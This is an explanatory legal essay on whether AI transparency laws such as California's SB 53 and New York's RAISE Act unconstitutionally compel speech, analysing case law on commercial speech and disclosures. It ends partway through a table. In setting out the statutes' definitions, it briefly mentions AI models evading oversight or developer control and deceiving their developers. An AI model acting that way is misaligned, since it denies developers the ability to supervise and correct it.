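# The compelled-speech objection to AI transparency laws such as California's SB 53

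## What the laws require, and the argument against them

The compelled-speech objection to AI transparency laws is the argument that a state violates the First Amendment when it makes AI companies publish safety plans and summaries of their risk assessments. The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people and companies to speak, as well as its power to silence them. Critics contend that these laws force companies to speak without a good enough reason.

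The first such law, and the model for the others, is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which would have made developers adopt safety protocols before training a large model and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the successor bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called the new approach "very light-touch". This approach is more open to constitutional challenge because a rule about what a company must post on its website regulates speech, whereas a rule about when it may release a model mostly regulates conduct.

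### What SB 53 makes developers publish

As enacted, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The main duties fall on large frontier developers, and the penalty clause names only them. In June 2026, the law firm Akerman estimated that perhaps a dozen companies met the same thresholds in an Illinois bill.

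Each large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The act requires the framework to cover ten topics. The developer must describe how it draws on national and international standards and industry best practice, sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, applies mitigations, reviews those mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house, and uses outside assessors. It must also describe when it updates the framework, how it secures unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) against theft or tampering, how it responds to safety incidents, what internal governance enforces these processes, and how it handles risks from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that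 a model gets around oversight.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information already available elsewhere in substantially similar form, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

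SB 53 lets each developer set its own thresholds and choose its own mitigations. But it requires the developer to "comply with" the framework it publishes, so a developer that departs from its own framework breaks the law. A developer that makes a material change to the framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The second public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. For frontier developers below the revenue threshold, the report contains little more than basic product information. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under the framework. They may put all of this in a system card or model card, the technical document that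 many developers already publish with a new model.

| Document | Who owes it | When | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Review at least yearly; material changes within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report: website, contact channel, release date, languages, output types, intended uses, restrictions on use | All frontier developers | Before or at deployment | The public |
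| Transparency report: summaries of risk assessments, their results, third-party involvement and other steps | Large frontier developers | Before or at deployment | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments for internal use of models | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state, in confidence |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state, in confidence |

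The two confidential filings go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the act exempts both from the state's public-records law. Reportable incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The office or the Attorney General may share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027, the office must also report each year, in anonymized and aggregated form, on the incidents it has reviewed.

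Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must then describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. LawAI, a legal research institute, says the right to redact can reduce a state's exposure to claims that it has taken a company's trade secrets. The right offers a state less protection against a free-speech claim, because a company that redacts its secrets must still write the rest of the document.

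SB 53 restricts speech as well as requiring it. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances. A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or file a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty.

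### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its final, amended form in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments replaced much of the legislature's original text with language close to California's, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the two statutes as a single regulatory template. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York also places oversight in a new office within its Department of Financial Services and allows penalties of up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

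Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, as in New York. Its distinctive requirement is a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. As Akerman describes the bill, auditors must see unredacted documents, and the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report on its website within 30 days of receiving the report. An Illinois developer will therefore have to publish another party's assessment of its conduct, including any material deviations the auditor found, which California does not require.

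### Three levels of review

After finding that a law compels speech, a court must still decide how strictly to scrutinize it before ruling on whether it is constitutional. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) distinguishes three possible levels of scrutiny.

- Strict scrutiny is the default for laws that dictate the content of speech. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, which means roughly that the state could not achieve its aim while burdening less speech. Few laws pass.
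- The *Central Hudson* test, named after a 1980 Supreme Court case about a utility's advertising, covers commercial speech, meaning speech tied to a commercial transaction. The state needs a substantial interest, and the rule must directly advance that interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Laws can survive this test, but the state has to work for it.
- The *Zauderer* test, from a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, is the lenient one. It covers required commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". The state may demand them if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and are neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws that reach this test survive it.

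The choice of test therefore often determines the outcome. Two judges could agree on every fact about SB 53 and still reach opposite results if one applied *Zauderer* and the other applied strict scrutiny.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the objection runs as follows.

1. The laws compel speech, because they make developers write and publish documents on subjects the state has chosen.
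2. The speech is not commercial, because a safety framework neither advertises a product nor proposes a sale.
3. Even if the speech is commercial, it is not "purely factual and uncontroversial", because a developer has to judge how serious a disputed danger is and whether its own precautions are adequate.
4. The laws fail the stricter test that then applies.

The conclusion is that the publication duties violate the First Amendment.

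The first premise is the least contested. Sokhansanj and Arnold treat it as established that a government regulates a company's speech when it compels the company to publish information about its products. The dispute is over premises 2 and 3, and a challenger needs to establish only one of them to get stricter review.

The two routes lead to different levels of scrutiny. If the speech is not commercial, strict scrutiny applies and the challenger is close to winning. If the speech is commercial but fails the "factual and uncontroversial" condition, courts usually apply *Central Hudson*, and the challenger must still persuade the court that the state's interest is weak, that publication does little to advance it, or that the law demands more than it needs to. Premise 4 is therefore a much bolder claim on the second route than on the first. A minority of judges would apply *Zauderer* only to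 disclosures that correct misleading advertising, so on their view a court could reach *Central Hudson* without deciding premise 3.

The argument applies more strongly to some parts of the statute than to others. A model's release date and the languages it supports hardly seem controversial. The case for stricter review is strongest against the risk summaries and the parts of the framework that call for judgment, such as the capability thresholds. SB 53 has a severability clause, so a court could strike down the risk summary requirement and leave the incident reports and whistleblower protections in force.

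### Who has made the objection

The clearest statement of the compelled-speech objection came before any of these laws was final. On 17 June 2025 NetChoice, a trade association that regularly sues states over internet regulation, asked New York Governor Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. Hedger (2025), in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, gave five reasons, the fifth being that the bill "compels speech about potential 'harms' of AI". He relied on *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 decision in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that California could not make online businesses report on the risks their services posed to children. In Hedger's view, requiring developers to describe how they would "reduce the risk of critical harm" created the same problem. NetChoice repeated the point the next day in a press release, *Gov. Hochul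 Should VETO the RAISE Act*.

Hedger's paragraph asserts premise 1 and hints at premise 3. It does not address whether the speech is commercial or which test should apply, and it was written about the bill as it stood in June 2025, before the amendments. The precedent he cites carries more weight in California than in New York, because Ninth Circuit decisions bind the federal trial courts that would hear a challenge to SB 53 but not those in New York. The letter also could have taken *Bonta* further, because the reports in that case went to the state in confidence and the court held that the First Amendment still applied to them. Confidentiality therefore does not automatically protect SB 53's filing requirements from a First Amendment challenge.

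Opponents of SB 53 raised almost no objections about speech in the legislative record. The Assembly committee's analysis of 11 September 2025 lists nine business groups as opposed or opposed unless amended, and reprints much of a joint letter from three of them: the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet. They complained that the bill singled out developers by size, left out companies that modify a model after its release, put trade secrets and security at risk, rewrote whistleblower law for one industry, and set a $1 million penalty that could punish a paperwork error. The reprinted passages contain no First Amendment argument. This is weak evidence about what the groups believed, because lobbyists bargaining for amendments may prefer to keep a constitutional claim for court.

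A challenger's lawyer could still adapt some of their policy objections to support premise 3. In criticizing the whistleblower provisions, the three groups wrote that in research there may be "significant disagreement on what actions constitute risk". TechNet later warned, in remarks quoted by Akerman, that the Illinois bill would require "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety.

The federal government has raised the issue in general terms. In Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Trump told the Secretary of Commerce to publish an evaluation of state AI laws within 90 days. The evaluation must identify, among other laws, those that "may compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information" in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The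 order does not name SB 53 or the RAISE Act, or assert that any existing disclosure law is unconstitutional. The only state law it describes is Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The order also creates a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws on the grounds that they interfere with interstate commerce, conflict with federal regulations, or are otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment.

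Another section of the order is in tension with the objection. It directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override conflicting state laws. The First Amendment restricts the federal government as much as it does the states, so the same four premises would apply to a federal standard that made developers publish the same risk summaries. The administration seems to object more to having fifty sets of rules than to mandatory disclosure itself.

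The evaluation was due in March 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, reported on 22 June that Commerce had still not published it. In its first case, the task force joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law, which the state repealed before it took effect.

Other prominent critics of state AI laws have relied instead on the Commerce Clause, which limits how far one state may burden trade with the others. Representatives Gabe Evans (2026) of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York cited it as their constitutional concern in February, when they asked the Commerce Department to put the RAISE Act on its list. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made the same argument in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*.

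Lawyers have given the speech argument more attention, mostly to assess it. Akerman called compelled speech the "most likely First Amendment battleground" for the Illinois law, but concluded that the required disclosures look more like facts about a company's procedures than ideological positions. Sokhansanj and Arnold don't think AI transparency laws are doomed, but they warn legislators that courts will no longer defer to a disclosure rule just because it requires facts.

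As of mid-2026, there was no sign that anyone had sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act on compelled-speech grounds. Sokhansanj and Arnold, writing in June, discuss a challenge to such laws as a possibility. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, from July, describes an indirect threat to SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 from xAI's suit against AB 2013, a separate California law on training data. The article would very likely have mentioned a direct challenge if there had been one. This may be partly because the companies with the best standing to sue have little desire to. Anthropic supported SB 53, telling a legislative committee that the bill would formalize what it and many of its competitors already did, and both Anthropic and OpenAI backed SB 315, the Illinois law.

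## Whether a published safety framework is commercial speech

Premise 1 is true of only some of SB 53's duties. The duty to publish a framework and transparency reports plainly compels speech, but the duty to follow the framework compels conduct. If a developer's framework says that it will test whether each model can help with biological weapons before release, SB 53 requires the developer to run those tests. Running them is not speech just because the developer first described them in writing.

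A challenger could answer that the duty to comply affects what a developer is willing to say, because a developer that risks a penalty for departing from its framework has a reason to write a vaguer one. Contract law and consumer-protection law also have this effect on every company that makes a promise. A court would more likely treat it as an added burden of the publication duty than as a separate violation.

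SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements resembles fraud law, but it does not require an intent to deceive or a victim who relied on the lie, as fraud usually does. That difference matters because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection merely by being false. But misleading commercial speech has no protection under *Central Hudson*, so the ban, too, is easier to defend if safety frameworks are commercial speech.

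The audience for a document also matters. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), a Ninth Circuit case about drug-price reports, Judge Koh wrote for the majority and Judge Bea wrote an opposing opinion. Koh separated "direct disclosure requirements", which make a company speak to the public or to another private party, from "government reporting requirements", which make it file information with an agency. Both trigger First Amendment review. For direct disclosures, she wrote, it is fairly well settled that strict scrutiny applies unless the speech is commercial. SB 53's framework and transparency reports go straight to the public, so the objection to them depends almost entirely on whether they are commercial speech (premise 2).

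### How courts define commercial speech

The Supreme Court's "core notion" of commercial speech is speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction, such as "This car is for sale at $20,000." Most business communication contains more than that. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), a contraceptive manufacturer wanted to mail pamphlets that promoted its products but also discussed venereal disease and family planning. The Court classed the pamphlets as commercial speech because of three features, now known as the *Bolger* factors: the company conceded that they were advertisements, they referred to particular products, and the company had an economic motive for mailing them. The Court added that speech can be commercial without having all three.

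The Ninth Circuit uses a wider test, under which speech can also be commercial if it "communicates the terms of an actual or potential transaction". The court has applied commercial-speech rules to contract negotiations, to a notice that landlords must give tenants before negotiating a buyout, and to a radio-frequency exposure warning that cell phone retailers had to give customers. Each gives one party to a possible deal information about it, though none is an advertisement in the ordinary sense. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that Judge Jesus Bernal relied on the same test in March 2026 when he found that AB 2013's training-data summaries were probably commercial speech.

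The core definition of commercial speech is speech that proposes a commercial transaction, and a safety framework fits it poorly because it offers nothing for sale. The framework fits the *Bolger* factors little better, since it is not an advertisement, it may cover all of the developer's models, and the developer publishes it because the law requires it. California's best argument is therefore that the framework meets *Central Hudson*'s broader definition, "expression related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience." The objectors' two leading Ninth Circuit cases show how far that definition extends.

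### The objectors' two best precedents

The first case concerned AB 587, a 2022 California law that required social media companies with at least $100 million in revenue to report to the Attorney General twice a year on their terms of service and content moderation. Companies had to state whether their terms defined certain categories, including hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation and foreign political interference, and provide any definitions. They also had to report figures on the posts they had flagged in each category. X Corp., the owner of the platform formerly called Twitter, sued. The trial court refused to block the law because it thought the reports met the lenient *Zauderer* test.

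In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a unanimous panel reversed that decision in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. The panel held that the reports on content categories did not propose a transaction and were not advertisements, and that the companies had no economic motive for making them. The reports were not commercial speech under the wider formula either, because they went beyond the terms of a deal and expressed a view about those terms, namely whether the company believed that certain kinds of speech "should be defined and proscribed". The panel therefore applied strict scrutiny, which California did not argue the provisions could survive, and ordered a preliminary injunction against them.

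Two of Smith's arguments about AB 587 would make SB 53 harder to defend. When the state called AB 587 a mere transparency measure, he replied that the relevant question was "transparency into what?" The trial court had also suggested that speech is commercial if it might help consumers choose a platform. Smith rejected this by imagining a law that made a company disclose its managers' political affiliations. Some customers would care about that information, but their interest would not make the disclosure commercial speech. California therefore cannot win on premise 2 just by showing that people who buy AI services would like to know how the developer manages risk.

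The same three judges had decided the second case, which NetChoice cited against the RAISE Act, nineteen days earlier. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Smith (2024) considered California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which required online businesses to write a report on each service that children were likely to use. The report had to identify any risk of "material detriment" to children from the way the business managed data. According to Koh's later account, the panel held that this requirement compelled businesses to "opine on potential harm to children". It classed these subjective opinions as non-commercial because they were disconnected from any economic transaction, and applied strict scrutiny. *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Portion of California AADC* (2024), by EPIC, a privacy group that had defended the law, describes the provision more narrowly, as making companies evaluate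 whether their use of children's data might steer children toward harmful content.

A catastrophic-risk report under SB 53 is much like the reports in these cases. The developer writes it to satisfy a legal duty and addresses it to the public, including people who will never buy anything from the company. The developer must also give its own view of a danger. Setting a threshold for catastrophic capability means judging how dangerous a model would have to be before the company should act, much as defining hate speech means judging which posts the company should remove. California lawmakers knew of the problem while writing AI bills. The Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025) reported that in July 2025 a legislative committee, in its analysis of a bill on companion chatbots, described *X Corp.* as "particularly instructive".

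### Existing policies and other people's speech

Parts of *X Corp.* also help the defense. Smith wrote that a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies "may be commercial speech", but that its opinions about those policies and its reasons for them were different in kind. The panel did not decide whether California could require companies to disclose their terms of service and describe how they enforce them. It also distinguished decisions from the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits, which had applied *Zauderer* to Texas and Florida laws that made platforms disclose their moderation practices in general terms, without requiring disclosures about particular controversial categories.

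California could argue that SB 53 contains two rules. The first regulates conduct by requiring a large developer to have a risk-management policy and follow it. The second requires the developer to publish that existing policy. The argument has some force because the developer chooses its own thresholds and describes its own procedures.

The argument that a framework is commercial speech has two weaknesses. First, AB 587 asked about moderation policies only if a company already had them, and Smith said that did not make the speech commercial. SB 53 goes further and requires the developer to adopt a policy. Second, Smith objected to a company having to recast its practices "in language prescribed by the State", and SB 53 supplies both the list of topics and the definition of catastrophic risk around which a developer must organize its answers. A court could see this as just a form with headings,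 like a nutrition label, or as the state setting the terms of a debate about AI. The required account of how the developer uses outside assessors is more like filling in a form, while the choice of thresholds is closer to a debate on the state's terms.

California's stronger reply is that both precedents involved judgments about other people's speech. AB 587 required platforms to report how they classified their users' posts, and the panel said the children's code deputized businesses "into serving as censors for the State". SB 53 requires a developer to report on the hazards of its own product. A company that reports whether its model can help someone carry out a cyberattack is not judging anyone's opinions or being pressured to remove lawful posts.

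This distinction works better against *NetChoice* than against *X Corp.* X Corp. had argued that AB 587 interfered with its editorial judgment and regulated "speech about speech", but the panel said it did not need to reach those arguments and relied on the political character of the views that companies had to reveal. A challenger could also argue that a chatbot's answers are speech, so a framework explaining which answers the developer will block is a kind of moderation policy. That argument would be weak for most of SB 53, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out itself and a model's escape from its developer's control. It would be stronger for the passages on expert-level help with weapons, where the hazard is what the model tells people.

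### The Oregon drug-price case

*Stolfi* is California's best precedent. It concerned a 2018 Oregon law covering drugs that cost at least $100 for a month's supply and rose in price by at least 10 percent in a year. The manufacturer must report its costs, revenue and profit to a state agency, along with the "factors that contributed to the price increase". The agency posts the reports online, except for trade secrets that the public interest does not require it to disclose. The industry's trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), challenged the law and won in the trial court. The Ninth Circuit reversed in August 2025, holding that the reports were commercial speech and that the law survived *Central Hudson*. Because the law passed that test, the stricter of the two for commercial speech, the majority did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied.

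Koh called the *Bolger* tests "inapt" for mandatory reports to the government because courts designed them to sort speech that companies had chosen to address to the public. A report to an agency is never an advertisement, and the company files it out of legal obligation, so reading the tests literally would make nearly every such report non-commercial. Oddly, a price notice in a television advertisement would then get less protection than the same notice in an annual filing, although the notice in the advertisement burdens the company more. Strict scrutiny would probably also apply to Form 990, the public tax return on which American charities describe their missions, finances and highest-paid staff. Koh would have reserved strict scrutiny for reports that make a company state political or ideological opinions, and she thought the reports in *X Corp.* and *NetChoice* did.

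That part of her opinion gives SB 53 only limited support. Koh did not rest the decision on it, because she concluded that Oregon's law survived even if courts presume that reporting laws face strict scrutiny. She was also discussing reports to a government agency, whereas developers publish SB 53's public documents directly. xAI draws the same distinction between AB 2013 and the Oregon law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California in xAI's case, replies that Oregon publishes most of what it collects, so the information reaches the public either way. Koh's reasoning more directly supports SB 53's confidential filings, as long as they do not require the kind of opinion at issue in *NetChoice*.

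The holding itself is more useful to California. Koh found the Oregon reports commercial because they gave buyers economic information about specific products on the market, even though drug prices are politically controversial and the reports revealed some of a company's internal decision-making. She observed that federal securities rules already make companies explain publicly what their executive pay programs are designed to reward. She also noted that the required information had "no independent expressive meaning" outside a commercial transaction. People debate a drug's distribution costs only in connection with the drug, whereas they argue about what counts as hate speech whether or not they use social media.

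Under that last test, a risk report falls between the two examples. A model's score on a hacking test means little apart from the model, while a developer's view of which capabilities could lead to mass death is part of a public debate that many people join without buying anything. *Stolfi* therefore supports treating the product-specific parts of SB 53's documents as commercial speech, but offers much less support for treating the general parts that way.

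Bea, dissenting in part, would have applied strict scrutiny to the part of the law that made companies explain their prices. He asked whether the content of a compelled statement resembled what people would otherwise disclose when proposing a deal. A buyer of a Ford pickup, he wrote, does not expect the dealer to explain the company's forecasts of tariffs or its estimates of competitors' prices. His test is stricter than Koh's, but it could favor the state on AI risk summaries because developers already issue safety documents when they launch products. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites recent system or model cards from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI itself. Bea would still object that the state is not entitled to demand all of a company's information just because the company volunteers some of it.

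PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. The docket of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026) shows that PhRMA applied for 30 more days to file its petition. The nonprofit's brief mistakenly describes this as a pending application for a stay of the Ninth Circuit's ruling. Justice Kagan granted the extension in January 2026, and PhRMA filed on 20 February. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* (2026), the petition asks whether a reporting law receives and survives intermediate scrutiny whenever it aims to correct "product-specific" gaps in what buyers know. In its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), xAI argues that laws compelling speech typically trigger strict scrutiny.

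On 22 June 2026 the Supreme Court invited the federal government to give its views on *Stolfi*. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*, explains that the Court does this in only about a dozen cases a term and that the request means the justices are seriously considering the case. Morgan works for a group that opposes the Oregon law and hopes for a reversal. When it made the request, the Court had not yet agreed to hear the case, and *Stolfi* binds courts in the Ninth Circuit unless the justices overturn it. A reversal would remove the main support for calling SB 53's risk summaries commercial, although the older product-warning cases would remain.

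### Climate reports and New York law

California's climate-disclosure laws are closer in structure to SB 53 than the social media or drug price laws are. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse-gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change and what they are doing about them. Like an SB 53 framework, an SB 261 report covers the whole company, assesses an uncertain danger and lists countermeasures. One difference is that an SB 261 report describes dangers to the company, which investors have an obvious reason to want to know about, while an SB 53 framework describes dangers to people outside it.

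The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups challenged both laws as compelled speech. A federal trial judge declined to block either one in August 2025. In November the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261 while the appeal was pending but let SB 253 stand. It had not decided the appeal by the end of 2025. The judges gave no reasons for the November order, so it is unclear which test they had in mind. Still, an objector to SB 53 would have predicted the outcome, since the judges blocked the law requiring a narrative report about risk and allowed the one requiring a count of emissions.

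Courts in New York would look to the Second Circuit, which in *Volokh v. James* (2025) considered a state law requiring social media networks to publish a policy on how they respond to complaints of "hateful conduct". Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cite the decision to argue that a state may require a business to give factual, uncontroversial information about the terms of its services. The panel did not finally rule on the law, but first asked New York's highest court whether it required networks to use the state's definition of hateful conduct. That question offers some support to the RAISE Act's defenders, because it implies that a duty to publish one's own policy is easier to justify than a duty to adopt the state's definitions.

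An older Second Circuit case may help them more. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), the court applied *Zauderer* to a Vermont law that required labels on products containing mercury, with advice on disposal. Because mercury in a landfill harms the public and not only the buyer, the case counters one of the better arguments for premise 2, that a disclosure about danger to third parties has nothing to do with the sale. But a framework, unlike Vermont's labels, is not attached to a product and does not state a fact about one.

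### A product report and a company-wide framework

Suppose a developer sells access to one model and keeps a more capable one for its own research. SB 53 requires a transparency report for the model on sale and a single framework that covers both. The commercial-speech tests apply differently to the two documents.

| Test | Transparency report for the model on sale | Framework covering both models |
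|---|---|---|
| Proposes a transaction | No | No |
| Is an advertisement | No, though it comes out with the product | No |
| Refers to a particular product | Yes | Only in part |
| Has an economic motive | Arguably, since developers issued similar documents before the law | Weaker, though some developers published frameworks voluntarily |
| Communicates terms of an actual or potential transaction | Yes for permitted uses; arguably for risk summaries | Arguably for the model on sale; no for the in-house model |

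The transparency report is much closer to a transaction. Its statement of intended uses and restrictions sets out what customers may do with the product, which is a term of the deal. The summary of risk assessments is a harder case, but it concerns the same product and is published while customers are deciding whether to use it. A hospital or bank choosing a model has reason to know whether the developer found that the model could evade controls. Under current Ninth Circuit law, the state should probably win on premise 2 for this document.

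The framework's passages on the in-house model concern something nobody can buy. California could argue that customers want to know whether their supplier is careful, but the hypothetical about managers' politics in *X Corp.* rules out an argument based on customer interest alone. Premise 2 is strongest here, and a challenger would try to extend it to the rest of the document by citing *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), where the Supreme Court held that commercial speech loses its commercial character when it is "inextricably intertwined" with fully protected speech. The state would answer that a developer can easily put its in-house procedures in a separate chapter, and that a court can strike down the duty to publish that chapter and leave the rest in force.

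## Whether risk disclosures are factual and uncontroversial, and what follows if they are not

Courts review commercial disclosures leniently only if the disclosures are also "purely factual and uncontroversial". Under premise 3, risk disclosures do not meet this condition. The quoted phrase comes from a dispute over a lawyer's newspaper advertisement.

### From a lawyer's advertisement to product warnings

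Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for clients injured by a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield. His ad said that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but not that they might still owe the costs of the case. Ohio disciplined him for the omission, and in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) the Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline. The Court reasoned that the First Amendment protects commercial speech mainly because consumers benefit from the information, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding a fact about his own terms. Ohio had made Zauderer complete a promise that would otherwise have misled people who did not know the difference between fees and costs, which is different from telling him what to believe about politics or religion.

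A developer that publishes a framework under SB 53 has not necessarily advertised anything or misled anyone, so lenient review is available only if *Zauderer* applies to disclosures that serve purposes other than preventing deception. A minority of judges think it does not, pointing out that the Supreme Court has upheld disclosure rules under the test only in cases about misleading advertising. Most appeals courts that have considered the question disagree. Sokhansanj and Arnold list rulings that applied the test to health warnings, country-of-origin labels on meat and companies' reasons for buying back their own shares. The Ninth Circuit took the broad view in 2019, although the judge in the AB 2013 case still preferred *Central Hudson*.

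California would have an argument even on the narrow view. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection complained that developers' model cards varied so much in detail that readers could wrongly conclude that some models were safer than others. But this is a weaker case of deception than Ohio's, because the differences between model cards could mislead readers even if no single developer did.

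### The two notices in *NIFLA*

The Supreme Court set limits on *Zauderer* in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required notices from crisis pregnancy centers, whose operators generally oppose abortion and try to dissuade women from having one. Licensed clinics had to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost contraception, prenatal care and abortion, and give them a telephone number. Unlicensed centers had to state, on site and in their advertising, that they were not licensed medical facilities and that no licensed provider supervised their services. The Court held, five to four, that both requirements were probably unconstitutional.

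Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, held that *Zauderer* did not cover the licensed clinics' notice because it described the state's services, not the clinics' own, and because one of those services was abortion, which he considered a controversial topic. He also found that the notice would fail even intermediate scrutiny. California said it wanted to inform low-income women, but it had exempted most of the community clinics that served them, and it could have run its own advertising campaign.

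The notice required of unlicensed centers stated a plain fact about the centers themselves, but it still failed. Thomas did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied, because he thought the requirement was unjustified and unduly burdensome either way. California had no evidence that women mistook the centers for licensed clinics, and a center that put up a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to add a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages.

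Thomas added that the Court was not questioning "health and safety warnings long considered permissible", or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. These exceptions give SB 53 limited help, because frontier AI frameworks are too new for anyone to have long considered them permissible, and whether SB 53's disclosures are factual and uncontroversial is the question in dispute. Justice Breyer warned in dissent that the passage would invite litigation.

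### Two readings of "uncontroversial"

On the narrow reading, only a heated political dispute makes a disclosure controversial. The city of Berkeley required phone retailers to tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket could expose them to more radio-frequency radiation than federal guidelines allowed. In *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit acknowledged disagreement about whether such radiation was dangerous but upheld the rule. The court reasoned that the notice accurately described the federal guidelines and did not force retailers to "take sides in a heated political controversy."

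On the wide reading, scientific disagreement is enough to make a disclosure controversial. Two later Ninth Circuit cases concerned Proposition 65, a California law that requires businesses to warn consumers about chemicals the state lists as causes of cancer. The 2022 case was about acrylamide, which forms when people fry or bake starchy foods. The court found a real scientific debate over whether acrylamide in food causes cancer in humans. It also thought the warning was misleading, because shoppers would take "known to cause cancer" to mean that scientists had settled the question.

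The 2023 case was about the weedkiller glyphosate. An international agency had classified it as probably carcinogenic, while the US Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators disagreed. California proposed a warning that mentioned both views, but the majority found it controversial because its overall message was that glyphosate was unsafe.

These decisions can be reconciled if the test is whether people dispute the required statement itself or only its subject. Berkeley's retailers had to report what the federal guidelines were, which nobody disputed, while the Proposition 65 warnings conveyed that a chemical was dangerous, which many scientists disputed. Sokhansanj and Arnold see a similar pattern, in which judges are more wary of disclosures that cast a product as harmful than of those that explain how it works, though they stress that this is not a formal rule.

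### Three items from SB 53

| What the developer must publish | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| The model's release date | Passes | Passes |
| The capability thresholds the developer has set for itself | Passes | Probably passes |
| Summarized results of its catastrophic-risk assessments | Probably passes | Test scores pass; conclusions about danger may fail |

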